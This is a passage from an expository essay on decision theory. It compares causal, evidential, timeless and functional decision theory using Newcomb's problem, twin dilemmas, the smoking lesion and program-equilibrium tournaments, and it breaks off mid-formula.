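Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same gap in the philosopher Frank Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs by offering bets. If I am deciding whether to accept a gamble, a side bet on whether I will accept it changes the prize for accepting, so my response shows what I want, not what I expect. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who criticised Spohn and Levi in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, accepted that such bets fail to measure credences but denied that the credences must therefore be missing. This seems right, because a method can fail to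 measure something that exists.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the thesis altogether. He argues, among other things, that an agent with no credences about his own choices would also lack credences about other things that depend on them. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will be worried.

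The same thing would happen in Newcomb's problem. If an agent always acts on its predisposition, and has credence x that it will one-box, its credence that box B is full is 0.01 + 0.98x. An agent with no credence about its own act has no credence about the box either. CDT doesn't need that credence here, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever it is. Joyce argued more generally, against Levi, that CDT doesn't force agents to predict their own acts.

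Levi thinks the damage is greater. In his description of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy is the probability of a choice given her prediction of it. An EDT agent needs the reverse, the probability of the prediction given the choice. To calculate this, the agent needs an unconditional probability that she predicted one-boxing, which, together with her accuracy, fixes a probability for the agent's own choice. If her accuracy is 99% and she was equally likely to predict either choice, the probability that she predicted one-boxing, given that the agent one-boxes, is 0.99. If she had only a 1% chance of predicting one-boxing, that probability falls to 0.5. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. But his argument depends on how the accuracy is defined. In the four-node graph, the predictor is 99% reliable given the player's predisposition, so the reverse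 calculation isn't needed when players always act on their predisposition.

Hájek also finds it strange that onlookers could have credences about what someone will do while the person herself, who has better evidence, could not. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that her evidence is of a different kind. They imagine the owner of a guesthouse asking a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. The guest is still making up his mind, so he can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast. A phone in his pocket could keep predicting his order in the meantime, and anyone who counts guest and phone as one agent can say that this agent has a credence about the toast. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words.

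Joyce's position supports them. He treats an agent's half-formed intention as a belief about what she will do, which she revises as she deliberates, so he allows the credences Levi wants to do without. But he also thinks it is always a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should", and that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. This is close to the thesis Vavova describes in *Deliberation and prediction*, that it isn't rational to take predictions of your own choice into account while you are deliberating.

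The program that outputs a makes a related mistake, since it uses a proof about what it will do to dismiss the alternative. Joyce's restriction would rule that out while still allowing the program to have beliefs about itself. But the restriction isn't an objection to TDT, because a one-boxer's reason for one-boxing is that she thinks the prediction depends in some way on what she chooses, not that she is likely to one-box.

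### Full self-knowledge makes EDT agree with CDT

The researcher Abram Demski supposed instead that an agent can know a great deal about itself, and asked when CDT and EDT would still disagree. The two theories can differ only when the act carries information about its causes. If the agent has already observed every direct cause of the act (its "parents" in the graph), the act provides no further information about what lies upstream, so the agent would choose the same act under either theory.

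We can see this in the product of factors that gives the probability of a complete state of affairs. The act contributes one factor, P(act | parents). Once the agent knows the parents, conditioning on the act divides the product by that factor, and intervening on the act deletes it. The remaining factors are the same either way, so

P(outcome | act, parents) = P(outcome | do(act), parents)

as long as the act has some probability above zero given its parents.

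To apply this to Newcomb's problem, suppose every player has a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting against their predisposition, so that neither act has probability zero. If an EDT agent reads its own brain scan before choosing, it uses the same probability of a full box to evaluate both acts, as a CDT agent with a scan does. It therefore two-boxes whatever the scan shows.

An agent that reliably does this is predisposed to two-box, so its scan will nearly always show that, and it can expect about $11,000. If it had never looked at the scan, it would have one-boxed and expected close to $990,000. When playing against a twin, an agent that already knows what their shared code will do learns nothing about the twin from its own act, so it defects.

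In the smoking lesion problem, the same self-knowledge helps the EDT agent, as Eells argues in what is called the tickle defence of EDT. If the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them an urge (the "tickle"), then among people who feel that urge equally strongly, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than abstainers. Once the agent has noticed its urge, the probability of cancer is the same for both acts, so the EDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent would.

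An EDT agent with full self-knowledge therefore two-boxes, defects and smokes. It now agrees with TDT about smoking, but no longer agrees with it in the other two tests, where a CDT agent never did. This counts against the idea that accuracy alone leads to TDT, because observing the causes of one's decision makes one's model of the world more accurate.

### When the agent knows only its own strategy

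Few agents can observe everything that influences them, so Demski looked for a weaker requirement. He lets the agent choose a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for its acts, and adds a node D for that strategy. He proves that CDT and EDT allow exactly the same mixed strategies under four conditions:

- The agent gives more than a minimal probability only to acts with the highest expected utility, as its own theory calculates it.
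- Every act keeps at least some tiny probability, so that EDT's conditional expectations are defined.
- The agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates the acts, and still endorses the strategy in the light of that knowledge. (Philosophers call this ratifiability.)
- D is the act's only direct cause.

D now plays the role of the brain scan. Suppose an agent knows that it two-boxes 99% of the time and leaves the rest to a randomiser. If it takes one box, it learns the randomiser's result but nothing new about the prediction, because the predictor could only have read its strategy. The box is equally likely to be full either way, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 under both theories.

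Demski also considers agents that know their strategy only approximately and whose choices vary smoothly with their beliefs. The act can then reveal a little about its causes, but the amount shrinks towards zero as the agent's self-knowledge improves. In another version he drops the randomiser, and D becomes the agent's estimate of what it will do. His example is a game of rock-paper-scissors between two people who are fairly good at predicting each other. If Alice notices that she is about to play rock, she worries that Bob has foreseen it and will play paper, so she switches to scissors, and then worries that he has foreseen that too. She never becomes certain of her move, and her beliefs about it behave much like a mixed strategy.

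The fourth condition is the most doubtful. A predictor who could foresee both the strategy and the randomiser would violate it, and an EDT agent facing her would one-box, because its act would still be evidence about her prediction. Demski concedes that the condition requires an absurd amount of trust in one's randomiser, and that critics could accuse him of smuggling causal reasoning into EDT. He replies that agents may have to learn their causal graphs by experimenting. If something else secretly influenced their supposedly random choices, they would probably draw the wrong graph and mistake causes of their acts for effects. He doesn't think this reply is very strong, and the reply also suggests that a CDT agent in such a world might come to treat the prediction as an effect of its act, and one-box.

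A commenter objected to the third condition. An agent that puts D into its graph would normally treat its act as excellent evidence about D, and therefore about whatever caused D. Reasoning that way is ordinary EDT. To get his result, Demski has to fix D before the agent considers its acts. The commenter also doubted that an introspective agent would conclude that only D influenced its act, since there might be noise.

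Demski later became much less optimistic about the general argument because of XOR blackmail. In this problem, a reliable predictor sends someone a letter demanding money if and only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has already struck, or the recipient will pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the disaster hasn't struck, but does nothing to prevent it. Demski's framework can't represent this case. He thinks there is an intuitive sense in which paying doesn't help, and that an EDT agent couldn't learn that sense of causation by experimenting.

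Self-knowledge can also fail because of how an agent is built. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski designs a smoking problem that the tickle defence can't solve. Half the robots in a population like smoking and gain 10 utility from it, while the other half lose 1. A hunter destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and any robot that is destroyed loses 100. A robot uses its utility function to calculate expected utilities, but the part that holds its beliefs can't access that function or observe the calculation, so the robot feels no tickle.

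All the robots occasionally smoke at random. A smoke-loving EDT robot can't smoke much more often than that, because smoking would become strong evidence that the hunter was coming. With equal numbers of each type, a commenter's formula implies that smoke-lovers smoke at 1.5 times the random rate. At that rate, a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, against about 50% for one that abstains. The extra 10-percentage-point risk of losing 100 cancels the pleasure of smoking, which is worth 10. A smoke-loving CDT robot uses a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover for both acts, so it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and it smokes.

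Demski uses this to offer a possible rationale for CDT's cut. If an agent could condition on all the inputs to its decision, CDT and EDT would agree. When it can't, CDT deletes the connections that full self-knowledge would make irrelevant. On this view, the cut compensates for the agent's incomplete knowledge of itself, and a CDT agent two-boxes because it reasons as though it had already seen its brain scan.

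But the robots don't settle the matter in CDT's favour. Another commenter changed the payoffs so that a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking if the hunter destroys it and loses 90 if he doesn't. Robots of the other type always lose 100 by smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. Only a smoke-lover would smoke, so a smoke-loving EDT robot that smokes can infer that the hunter will destroy it, and it correctly expects to gain 10. A CDT robot uses its prior probability of 0.5, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. A third commenter defended the CDT robot, arguing that it doesn't know which type it is and could find out only from information outside the stated problem. Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, so these examples may be better evidence about this kind of self-ignorance than about CDT or EDT.

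A supporter of TDT could most easily challenge the result over what the agents evaluate. Demski's agents compare acts while taking their strategy as known. He acknowledges that CDT and EDT could disagree again if the agents compared strategies instead. He excludes this because an agent that already knows its strategy can't sensibly condition on having a different one, but he says this reasoning is much too fast. Whether the agent compares acts or strategies makes a large difference in Newcomb's problem. An agent that has observed D can only compare acts given D, and two-boxing is the best of these. If D is still open and the predictor reads it, the agent can compare values of D, and even a CDT agent that intervenes on D will one-box.

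Demski compares full introspection to knowing the output of one's own algorithm in advance. TDT requires that the agent has not yet set that output.

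## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

In TDT, the output that the agent has not yet settled gets its own node in the causal graph. This logical node stands for the result of an abstract computation, and arrows run from it to everything that carries out or predicts that computation, such as the agent's act, a twin's act and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. The agent applies the do-formula to the logical node rather than to its physical act. Yudkowsky first argues for logical nodes without mentioning decisions. He thinks a graph with only physical nodes gives the wrong probabilities even for a pair of calculators.

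### Two calculators and one sum

Causal graphs rely on an assumption called the Markov condition: once you know a node's direct causes, only its effects can give you more information about it. If two nodes stay correlated after you know all their direct causes, and neither affects the other, the graph is missing something.

In Yudkowsky's first example, the graph is missing a node for a physical event. He rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. A confederate in each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two sums are correlated. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number on the slip must be at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. A graph containing only the two local dice would make the sums independent. Adding a node for the first roll fixes the graph, because someone who has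 seen the slip and both dice can learn nothing about one sum from the other.

Two calculators now take the place of the confederates, both set to multiply 678 by 987. You inspect every transistor and confirm that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%. You have now observed every physical cause of what the calculators will display. By the Markov condition, the displays must then be independent in a purely physical graph, with a 25% chance that both show 669,186, a 25% chance that both show 669,168, and a 50% chance that they disagree.

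Those probabilities are a poor guide to betting. If a ticket pays $100 when the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186 and the Neptunian one shows 669,168, a 25% chance of winning would make it worth $25, but Yudkowsky says you wouldn't pay ten cents for it. Another ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186 or the Neptunian one shows 669,168. Under the physical graph, this ticket has a 75% chance of winning and is worth about $1.58, but it actually always wins, because one of the two conditions holds whichever answer is right.

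Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. For calculating probabilities, this node is a common cause. You can learn the answer from one display and use it to predict the other. Once you know the answer, seeing one display doesn't help you predict the other, apart from hardware faults. He denies that this commits him to abstract objects that act on physical ones. Physics has no fundamental object called a calculator either, yet a graph with a node labelled "calculator" can predict well. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs wouldn't need logical nodes, because it would already know the answer.

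The calculator example convincingly shows that a good model needs a variable linking the two displays. TDT also needs someone to be able to choose that variable's value, and the example doesn't show this. A diagram can get the statistics right even if its arrows don't stand for influence.

### Putting the decision into the graph

Yudkowsky's second step is to treat the agent's decision as the output of such a computation. He worries that the standard do-formula makes a decision look as if it came from nowhere. One can redraw an intervention as an extra node, with one setting that leaves a variable alone and others that force it to a particular value. This node has no causes in the graph. The decision can still have causes, but leaving them out assumes that they have no other connection to the rest of the graph. Clinical researchers ensure this by assigning treatments with a coin flip, because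 their own choices might depend on something that also affects the patients' recovery. In Newcomb's problem the assumption is false, since the predictor has studied the causes of the choice.

Yudkowsky describes how the prediction could be made for Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. Soon after 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, run the copy, and put the million in box B if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recorded instructions and chooses. The graph has a node for Andy's state at 7 a.m., with arrows to both the copy's choice and Andy's. Standard CDT can include that node. But an observer could examine Andy's 7 a.m. state completely, be unable to work out what he will do, and still expect the copy and the original to agree. The graph therefore also needs a logical node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with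 arrows to both choices.

Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand such games. Whenever a player takes only box B, Bob correctly infers that it holds a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he deletes the arrows into his act and treats the box's contents as unrelated to his choice. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. Like Soares and Fallenstein, he also objects that the cut graph lets two runs of the same computation give different outputs. Yudkowsky allows an agent to reason about something impossible if it hasn't yet discovered the impossibility, as mathematicians once reasoned about Fermat's Last Theorem being false, but he rules out worlds that the agent can already see are inconsistent.

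Many predictors won't run an exact copy of Andy. One might simulate a million Andys in rooms painted every colour except that of the real room, and find that 999 in 1,000 take one box. Yudkowsky represents this with an arrow from Andy's logical node to the prediction, plus a small probability of error. He chooses that direction for a practical reason, because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction wouldn't change what Andy does.

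He calls this solution "somewhat ad-hoc" and doubts that causal graphs are well suited to relations between mathematical facts. If A implies B and B implies C, knowing A settles C, whereas knowing A can leave C uncertain if the links are causal. The rule for drawing the graph is therefore least developed where TDT most depends on it, in determining what else would be different if a computation had a different output.

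### TDT on the three tests

Yudkowsky gave the decision rule in an earlier forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In the notation used for CDT, it is:

EU(a) = Σ U(outcome) · P(outcome | do(my computation outputs a))

In Newcomb's problem, the logical node has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction, which matches the output 99% of the time. Setting the node therefore gives the same values that EDT gets by conditioning on the act. Against an exact twin, the node has an arrow to each player's act, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. In the smoking lesion problem, if the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of having the lesion, its chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 whichever output it considers.

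| Test | Output and its value | Output and its value |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box: $990,000 | two-box: $11,000 |
| Exact twin | cooperate: 2 | defect: 1 |
| Smoking lesion | smoke: $501,000 | abstain: $500,000 |

The smoking result requires that no arrow run in either direction between the logical node and the lesion. No arrow runs from the node to the lesion because a lesion doesn't run or predict anybody's decision computation. In the other direction, the lesion does affect whether people smoke, so Yudkowsky has the agent condition on the starting state of its computation before it considers the output. The lesion may influence which computation a person runs, or supply a craving as one of its inputs, but it doesn't affect what that computation returns for that input. Similarly, the weather might affect which sum you type into a calculator but can't affect the answer. If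 the agent learns from its craving that it probably has the lesion, it uses the higher risk to evaluate both outputs.

In the chewing-gum version, Yudkowsky asks how the correlation could arise. If everybody followed CDT, everyone who had read the research would chew gum, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore imagines a population in which people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while carriers run a different decision algorithm and chew it. His graph has one logical node for each algorithm, and the gene determines which algorithm controls a person's behaviour. A carrier who sets the output of his own algorithm to "chew" doesn't change whether he has the gene, but he does lower his risk of a fatal abscess.

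### The restatement in functional decision theory

FDT expresses the same idea in terms of mathematical functions. A decision function takes beliefs and goals and selects an action. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed decision function and to ask which output would lead to the best outcome. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on it. They use the term to distinguish this relation from causal dependence and mere correlation.

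The predictor's action in Newcomb's problem depends on the output of the agent's decision function as long as she has an accurate model of that function, even if she doesn't compute it as a twin does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this model to a twin inside her mind. If the model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but doesn't disappear. Similarly, someone who sees a calculator add 6,288 and 1,048 and display 7,336 can be confident that another calculator will display the same result, even though a cosmic ray might have interfered with one of them. The FDT agent therefore one-boxes, as a TDT agent does.

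A lesion contains no model of the agent, so its correlation with smoking is merely statistical, and the FDT agent treats its risk of cancer as the same whether or not it smokes. FDT's answers on all three tests depend on distinguishing things that represent a decision from things that merely correlate with it. The test problems make this easy by stipulating which is which.

### The same formula at a different node

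There are specific grounds for the claim that CDT needs only a better graph. TDT uses expected utility, causal graphs and the do-operation, just as CDT does. Yudkowsky argues that his diagrams represent physical reality better than standard ones, and that other decision theories behave oddly because they lack the means to represent it. Yudkowsky and Soares even have an FDT agent ask what its decision procedure's output *causes*. A participant in one LessWrong discussion concluded that the only difference is that TDT gets a roughly correct causal graph and CDT doesn't.

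We can check this by giving a CDT agent the TDT graph. Suppose Andy initially thinks there is a 60% chance that his computation will output "one-box". Since the experimenters run an exact copy of it, he also thinks there is a 60% chance that box B is full. He and a TDT agent agree about every node, arrow and probability.

| Where Andy intervenes | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
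| His bodily act at 8 a.m. | $600,000 | $601,000 |
| The output of his computation | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Intervening on the act deletes the arrow to it from the logical node, which is just one more thing upstream of the act, like the brain scans and genes in more detailed physical graphs. So the forum remark is wrong if it means that adding the node is enough. Yudkowsky likewise stresses that one can use his diagrams to work out probabilities without accepting the timeless decision rule. The better graph gives the agent another place to intervene, but the agent still needs a reason to intervene there.

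A more careful proposal on LessWrong presented timelessness as a conservative extension of CDT, which leaves CDT's advice unchanged in ordinary problems. It adds a relation of "entanglement" between agents. In one version, two agents are entangled over a pair of decision problems if, for every set of beliefs, they would make the same choice as each other in each problem. An agent then treats the choices of agents entangled with it as varying with its own. If there are no such agents, it decides as CDT recommends. On the standard tests, the agent cooperates with an exact twin and one-boxes against a predictor who runs an exact copy of it. It also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because a lesion isn't an agent with beliefs and so can't be entangled with anyone.

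This is probably the most attractive form of the claim, since it specifies exactly what CDT would have to add. The addition is needed because entanglement is a fact about what two functions return across all possible beliefs, and an ordinary causal graph has no arrows for such facts. The strict definition also doesn't cover a predictor who is right only 99% of the time, because she doesn't match the agent for every set of beliefs. One supporter suggested letting the agent's decision pass along any correlation learned from data. That would cover the fallible predictor, but it would also cover the smoking lesion, so the agent would give up smoking. In Pearl's graphs, a double-headed arrow between two variables usually stands for a hidden common cause, and intervening on one variable is supposed to leave the other unchanged.

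There is also some reason to doubt that TDT is a *causal* decision theory. In the three tests, no arrows lead into the logical node, so the do-operation has nothing to delete, and conditioning on the output gives the same values as intervening on it. Demski notes in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* that people commonly add a node for the result of the agent's abstract algorithm, and that this node captures the correlation that lets EDT cooperate and one-box. An EDT agent that conditioned on this node instead of on its act would also smoke, since the output carries no information about the lesion. One could therefore describe TDT equally well as EDT with a better choice of variable. A causal theorist could reply that leaving out an arrow between the lesion and the output is itself a causal judgement. The two descriptions would stop being equivalent if the agent's computation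 depended on other computations, because the do-operation would then have arrows to delete. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists graphs of that kind among the theory's unfinished parts.

### What it means to set a logical node

A causal theorist can refuse to intervene on the logical node because it isn't a physical event. The answer to 678 × 987 has no date or location, and no one could change it in an experiment to see what happened to the calculators. For every other node in a causal graph, one can learn what an intervention does, at least in principle, by performing it. Yudkowsky's practical test for the direction of the arrow, which is to alter Andy's computation and watch the prediction change, doesn't intervene on the logical node, because an experimenter who alters Andy's code makes him run a different computation rather than making the original one return something else.

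He would presumably answer that logical nodes are part of a map. They represent the agent's uncertainty, and he says only that this uncertainty behaves in a "causelike" way. This is a good reason to use the nodes to assign probabilities, but a weaker reply to someone who thinks a decision should depend on what the agent can bring about, because the agent's uncertainty about the box can change without anything happening to the box.

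The supposition can also be mathematically impossible. If Andy's computation in fact returns "two-box", then "Andy's computation returns one-box" is mathematically false. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks there is no good model for supposing impossible things. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose there is a largest prime, derive an absurdity, and conclude that there is none. In that kind of reasoning, an impossible supposition implies every statement. If FDT worked the same way, supposing that it recommended two-boxing would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

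TDT's graph offers a partial reply. Surgery sets the value of one node and recomputes what lies downstream, without deriving all the consequences of a false statement, so the agent never reaches a contradiction. The program in the one-player game avoided spurious proofs in the same way, by substituting an output instead of deducing from it. But this only works if something determines which mathematical facts are downstream. Schwarz asks us to suppose that FDT actually gives one output for problem P and another for problem P′. If we can't hold the output for P′ fixed when we suppose a different output for P, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares treat how to make such suppositions as the main open question for FDT.

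Schwarz also argues that the supposition would make the agent's probabilities incoherent. The agent gives the supposed output a probability of 1, but presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the output is false. This is a serious problem for the FDT paper's claim that Joyce's theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from constraints on preference, carries over to FDT, because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. As an objection to logical nodes in general, though, it seems too broad, because it would also count against sensible reasoning. Someone who sensibly gives 50% to each possible answer to 678 × 987 is incoherent by the same standard, since arithmetic settles the answer. However, the calculator bettor never has to keep a supposition after learning that it is false. A TDT agent that worked out its own output too early would have to do this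 to consider the alternative, and Yudkowsky's ban on visibly inconsistent worlds would forbid it.

We might avoid impossible suppositions. Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could easily have been true, even if the agent would then not have been following FDT. This would probably be enough in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined what kind of agent she was dealing with. It is less clear that it would work with a twin, whose brain or computer is a separate physical object. If the agent supposes only that it is itself the cooperating kind, nothing follows about the twin, unless the supposition also changes whatever made them alike. The logical node covers both players, which may be the best reason to put up with its oddities.

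Schwarz thinks the logical node covers too much. In a case he calls Procreation, a man who values existing is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his position would remain childless and have a much better life. The logical node in the son's graph has an arrow to his father's act as well as his own, because his model of his family is accurate. A defender of FDT could question whether father and son, with different memories and circumstances, really computed the same function on the same input. But that reply might also exclude ordinary predictors, since their models of an agent don't match the agent exactly either.

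In Procreation, FDT agents do worse, which counts against the claim that they do better overall. Schwarz adds that someone might set out to punish FDT agents and reward CDT agents, and that it would be unwise to build an FDT agent for that environment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the second point that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for the procedure they use, as it would if a predictor gave money only to people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, however the agent arrives at it. This reply doesn't help with Procreation, where nobody is rewarding or punishing procedures.

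Schwarz also describes a CDT agent that cooperates with a twin. In his version of the dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each clone cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, they serve two years in total if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is never worse, so a CDT agent with these preferences can cooperate without logical nodes in her causal graph. But she cooperates because she cares about the other clone, and as Schwarz says, she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

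### Would an agent find this graph by itself?

Even if logical nodes are legitimate, the claim about CDT is true only if an agent would start using and intervening on them without being built to. Two participants in another LessWrong exchange disagreed about whether this would happen. One argued that TDT is essentially what you get when a CDT agent thinks about many possible worlds, and that a superintelligence that ignored other possible worlds would be strangely limited. The other agreed that an agent could reason in TDT's way, approve of itself and be highly effective, but denied that agents would do so by default. Learning about TDT doesn't turn an agent into a TDT agent. The branches of reality that some physicists believe in are also different from the possible worlds used in TDT, in which the agent's computation returns a different output.

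The sceptic seems to have the stronger argument. A CDT agent can understand TDT and calculate the value of following it, but it does so with its own formula, which gives TDT no credit for the million if the boxes are already filled. Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining a causal agent that faces Newcomb's problem on behalf of humanity, with ten dollars in box A and, perhaps, a device that would save the Earth in box B. The agent agrees that it would have been better to adopt a one-boxing algorithm in advance, or even to be the sort of agent that switches algorithms at the last moment. But it thinks it is now too late to become that sort of agent, so it takes both boxes. Soares predicts in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* that a powerful CDT agent would soon stop using CDT, but he means that it would modify itself, which the claim under discussion rules out.

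More accurate information can move a CDT agent away from TDT's answer. Suppose that in 10% of games the predictor fills box B after seeing the agent's choice, and in the other 90% she fills it beforehand, based on a prediction that is always right. A CDT agent that doesn't know which kind of game it is in takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing a million dollars to appear is worth $100,000 and box A holds only $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so the agent always gets the million. Now suppose that, before the predictor acts, a friend offers to tell the agent which kind of game it will be. If the agent listens, it will take both boxes in 90% of games and get only $1,000 in those, so its expected winnings fall to 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900. By CDT's standards, the agent should pay up to $899,100 to avoid being told. A TDT agent would take one box in both kinds of game,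 so it has no reason to refuse the information.

An agent that learned its causal graph from experience might do better than one that derived it by reasoning. Another LessWrong commenter imagined several copies of AIXI, an idealised learning agent, each connected to its own robotic arm. Because the copies are identical, the arms always move in unison, so each copy would learn that it controls all of them and would need extra data to conclude otherwise. Such an agent would treat its copies' movements as effects of its own actions, and would presumably cooperate with them without needing the concept of logical nodes.

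That result depends on what the agents have observed. If each copy sometimes moved its arm according to its own coin flips, the arms would stop moving together, and each copy would find that it controlled only one arm. The do-formula predicts experiments correctly under these conditions. When the copies went back to deliberating, the arms would move in unison again, and each copy would have to decide which set of data described its choice, which it could not determine from the data. An agent in Newcomb's problem also starts with more knowledge than these copies do, because it knows that the predictor moved before it chose.

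## Choosing or rewriting a program as a causal act

In Newcomb's problem and the twin problem, nothing the agent does can affect the prediction or the twin. But if the agent writes a program that others read before they decide what to do, ordinary physical arrows run from the agent's choice to the predictions about it, and even standard CDT takes them into account. In 2012, two LessWrong users, orthonormal and Vaniver, argued about whether CDT could act like TDT in a tournament with this setup, and much of their disagreement was about who was making the choice.

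### A program that imitates simpler ones

In orthonormal's tournament in *Decision Theories*, each entrant submits a program that plays one-on-one games against other programs. Both programs can read each other's source code and the code of the game, but they keep no memories between rounds. A program may meet exact copies of itself, but its entrant collects only the prizes that the original wins. orthonormal doesn't let programs modify themselves, both to keep the analysis simple and because it would be more impressive to find programs that cooperate without doing so.

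His CDT program tries to deduce the opponent's move and plays the best reply to it. If it can't deduce the move, it plays its part in a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player would gain by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it defects either way, even against a copy of itself.

To get TDT's behaviour, orthonormal had his program, X, compute how the opponent would respond to a simpler program in X's place. In his first draft, X checked only programs that always make the same move. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can easily tell what such programs will do, and fills box B only for the one that always one-boxes. X copies that program's move and takes one box.

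This draft had two faults. First, X defects against a copy of itself. The copy would defect against both a program that always cooperates and one that always defects, so X calculates that always cooperating would score 0 and always defecting would score 1. Second, when a weak predictor can understand the simple one-boxer but not X, X takes one box and finds it empty.

The final version considers simple programs that can respond to the opponent. Each tries to deduce the opponent's move and answers it according to a fixed rule. With two moves available there are four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the opponent's move, or do the opposite. X then proceeds as follows:

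1. Deduce how the opponent would reply to each simple program, and what that program would score.
2. Pick the program with the highest score.
3. Try to prove that the opponent, when it reads X's own code, will act so that X gets at least that score.
4. If the proof succeeds, make the move the simple program would make. Otherwise, play the default Nash equilibrium.

X defects against an opponent that always cooperates, because always defecting scores 3. Against a copy of X, the copying rule scores 2, because the copy cooperates with a program that will match its move. No rule can score 3 against the copy, since step 3 keeps it from cooperating with a program that defects. X therefore aims for mutual cooperation, and will cooperate if it can prove that its copy does too.

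The copy searches for a proof of the same thing about X, so each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. Löb's theorem, which led the naive program to a spurious proof, resolves this circularity. Let S be "the copy cooperates with X", and suppose S had a proof. X would find it and cooperate. The copy's own search would then succeed, so the copy would cooperate and S would be true. The formal system can therefore prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". By Löb's theorem it can then prove S, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

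orthonormal later added a warning that the main result was flawed as posted. He had at first thought the flaw was fatal, but then found a fix. The warning doesn't say what was wrong, but a commenter had noticed a gap in the argument from Löb's theorem. If X cooperates, it doesn't follow that the copy can prove this. The copy would also have to prove that X will find its proof, and a program that searches for a limited time might give up even though a proof exists.

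A footnote to the post lists three ways to close this gap. The players could use an oracle to determine what is provable, but then they would no longer be ordinary programs. They could search for a proof forever, but then they would never move if no proof existed. Their programmer could also work out an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof and make them search at least that far. The last option seems the most useful because both players would still be programs that always finish.

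orthonormal called the program an instance of TDT because of how it behaves. He recalled Yudkowsky's description of a TDT agent as one that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if its opponent would one-box with the TDT agent as the predictor, and X follows the same pattern. But X has no causal graph and no logical node. Somebody also has to tell it which part of the world is itself, which parts are other agents and which are "dumb matter", and a commenter objected that the world doesn't divide up so cleanly. X is a poor negotiator as well. It insists on the best deal its opponent would accept from a simple program, so two such programs with different favourite deals reach no deal at all.

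### Vaniver's three programs

Vaniver thought all this could be done with ordinary game theory. One could list the strategies each side can use rather than the moves, work out the result for every pair, and look for the best Nash equilibrium. orthonormal was doubtful and challenged Vaniver to write out a Prisoner's Dilemma in which CDT agents choosing strategies would cooperate.

Vaniver replied with a table of three programs. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used for the twin problem, and the row programmer's payoff first, the table is:

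| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria. If both programmers submit DefectBot, each gets 1, and neither can get more by switching alone. If both submit CliqueBot, each gets 2, and a programmer who switched alone would get 1 with DefectBot or 0 with CooperateBot. In every other cell, at least one programmer would gain by switching. For example, if one submits CliqueBot and the other DefectBot, the second programmer would get 2 instead of 1 by submitting CliqueBot too.

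CliqueBot also weakly dominates DefectBot, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. The two programs score the same against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but CliqueBot scores one point more against CliqueBot. Let c be the probability that the other programmer submits CooperateBot, and q the probability that she submits CliqueBot. The expected payoffs are:

CooperateBot: 2c

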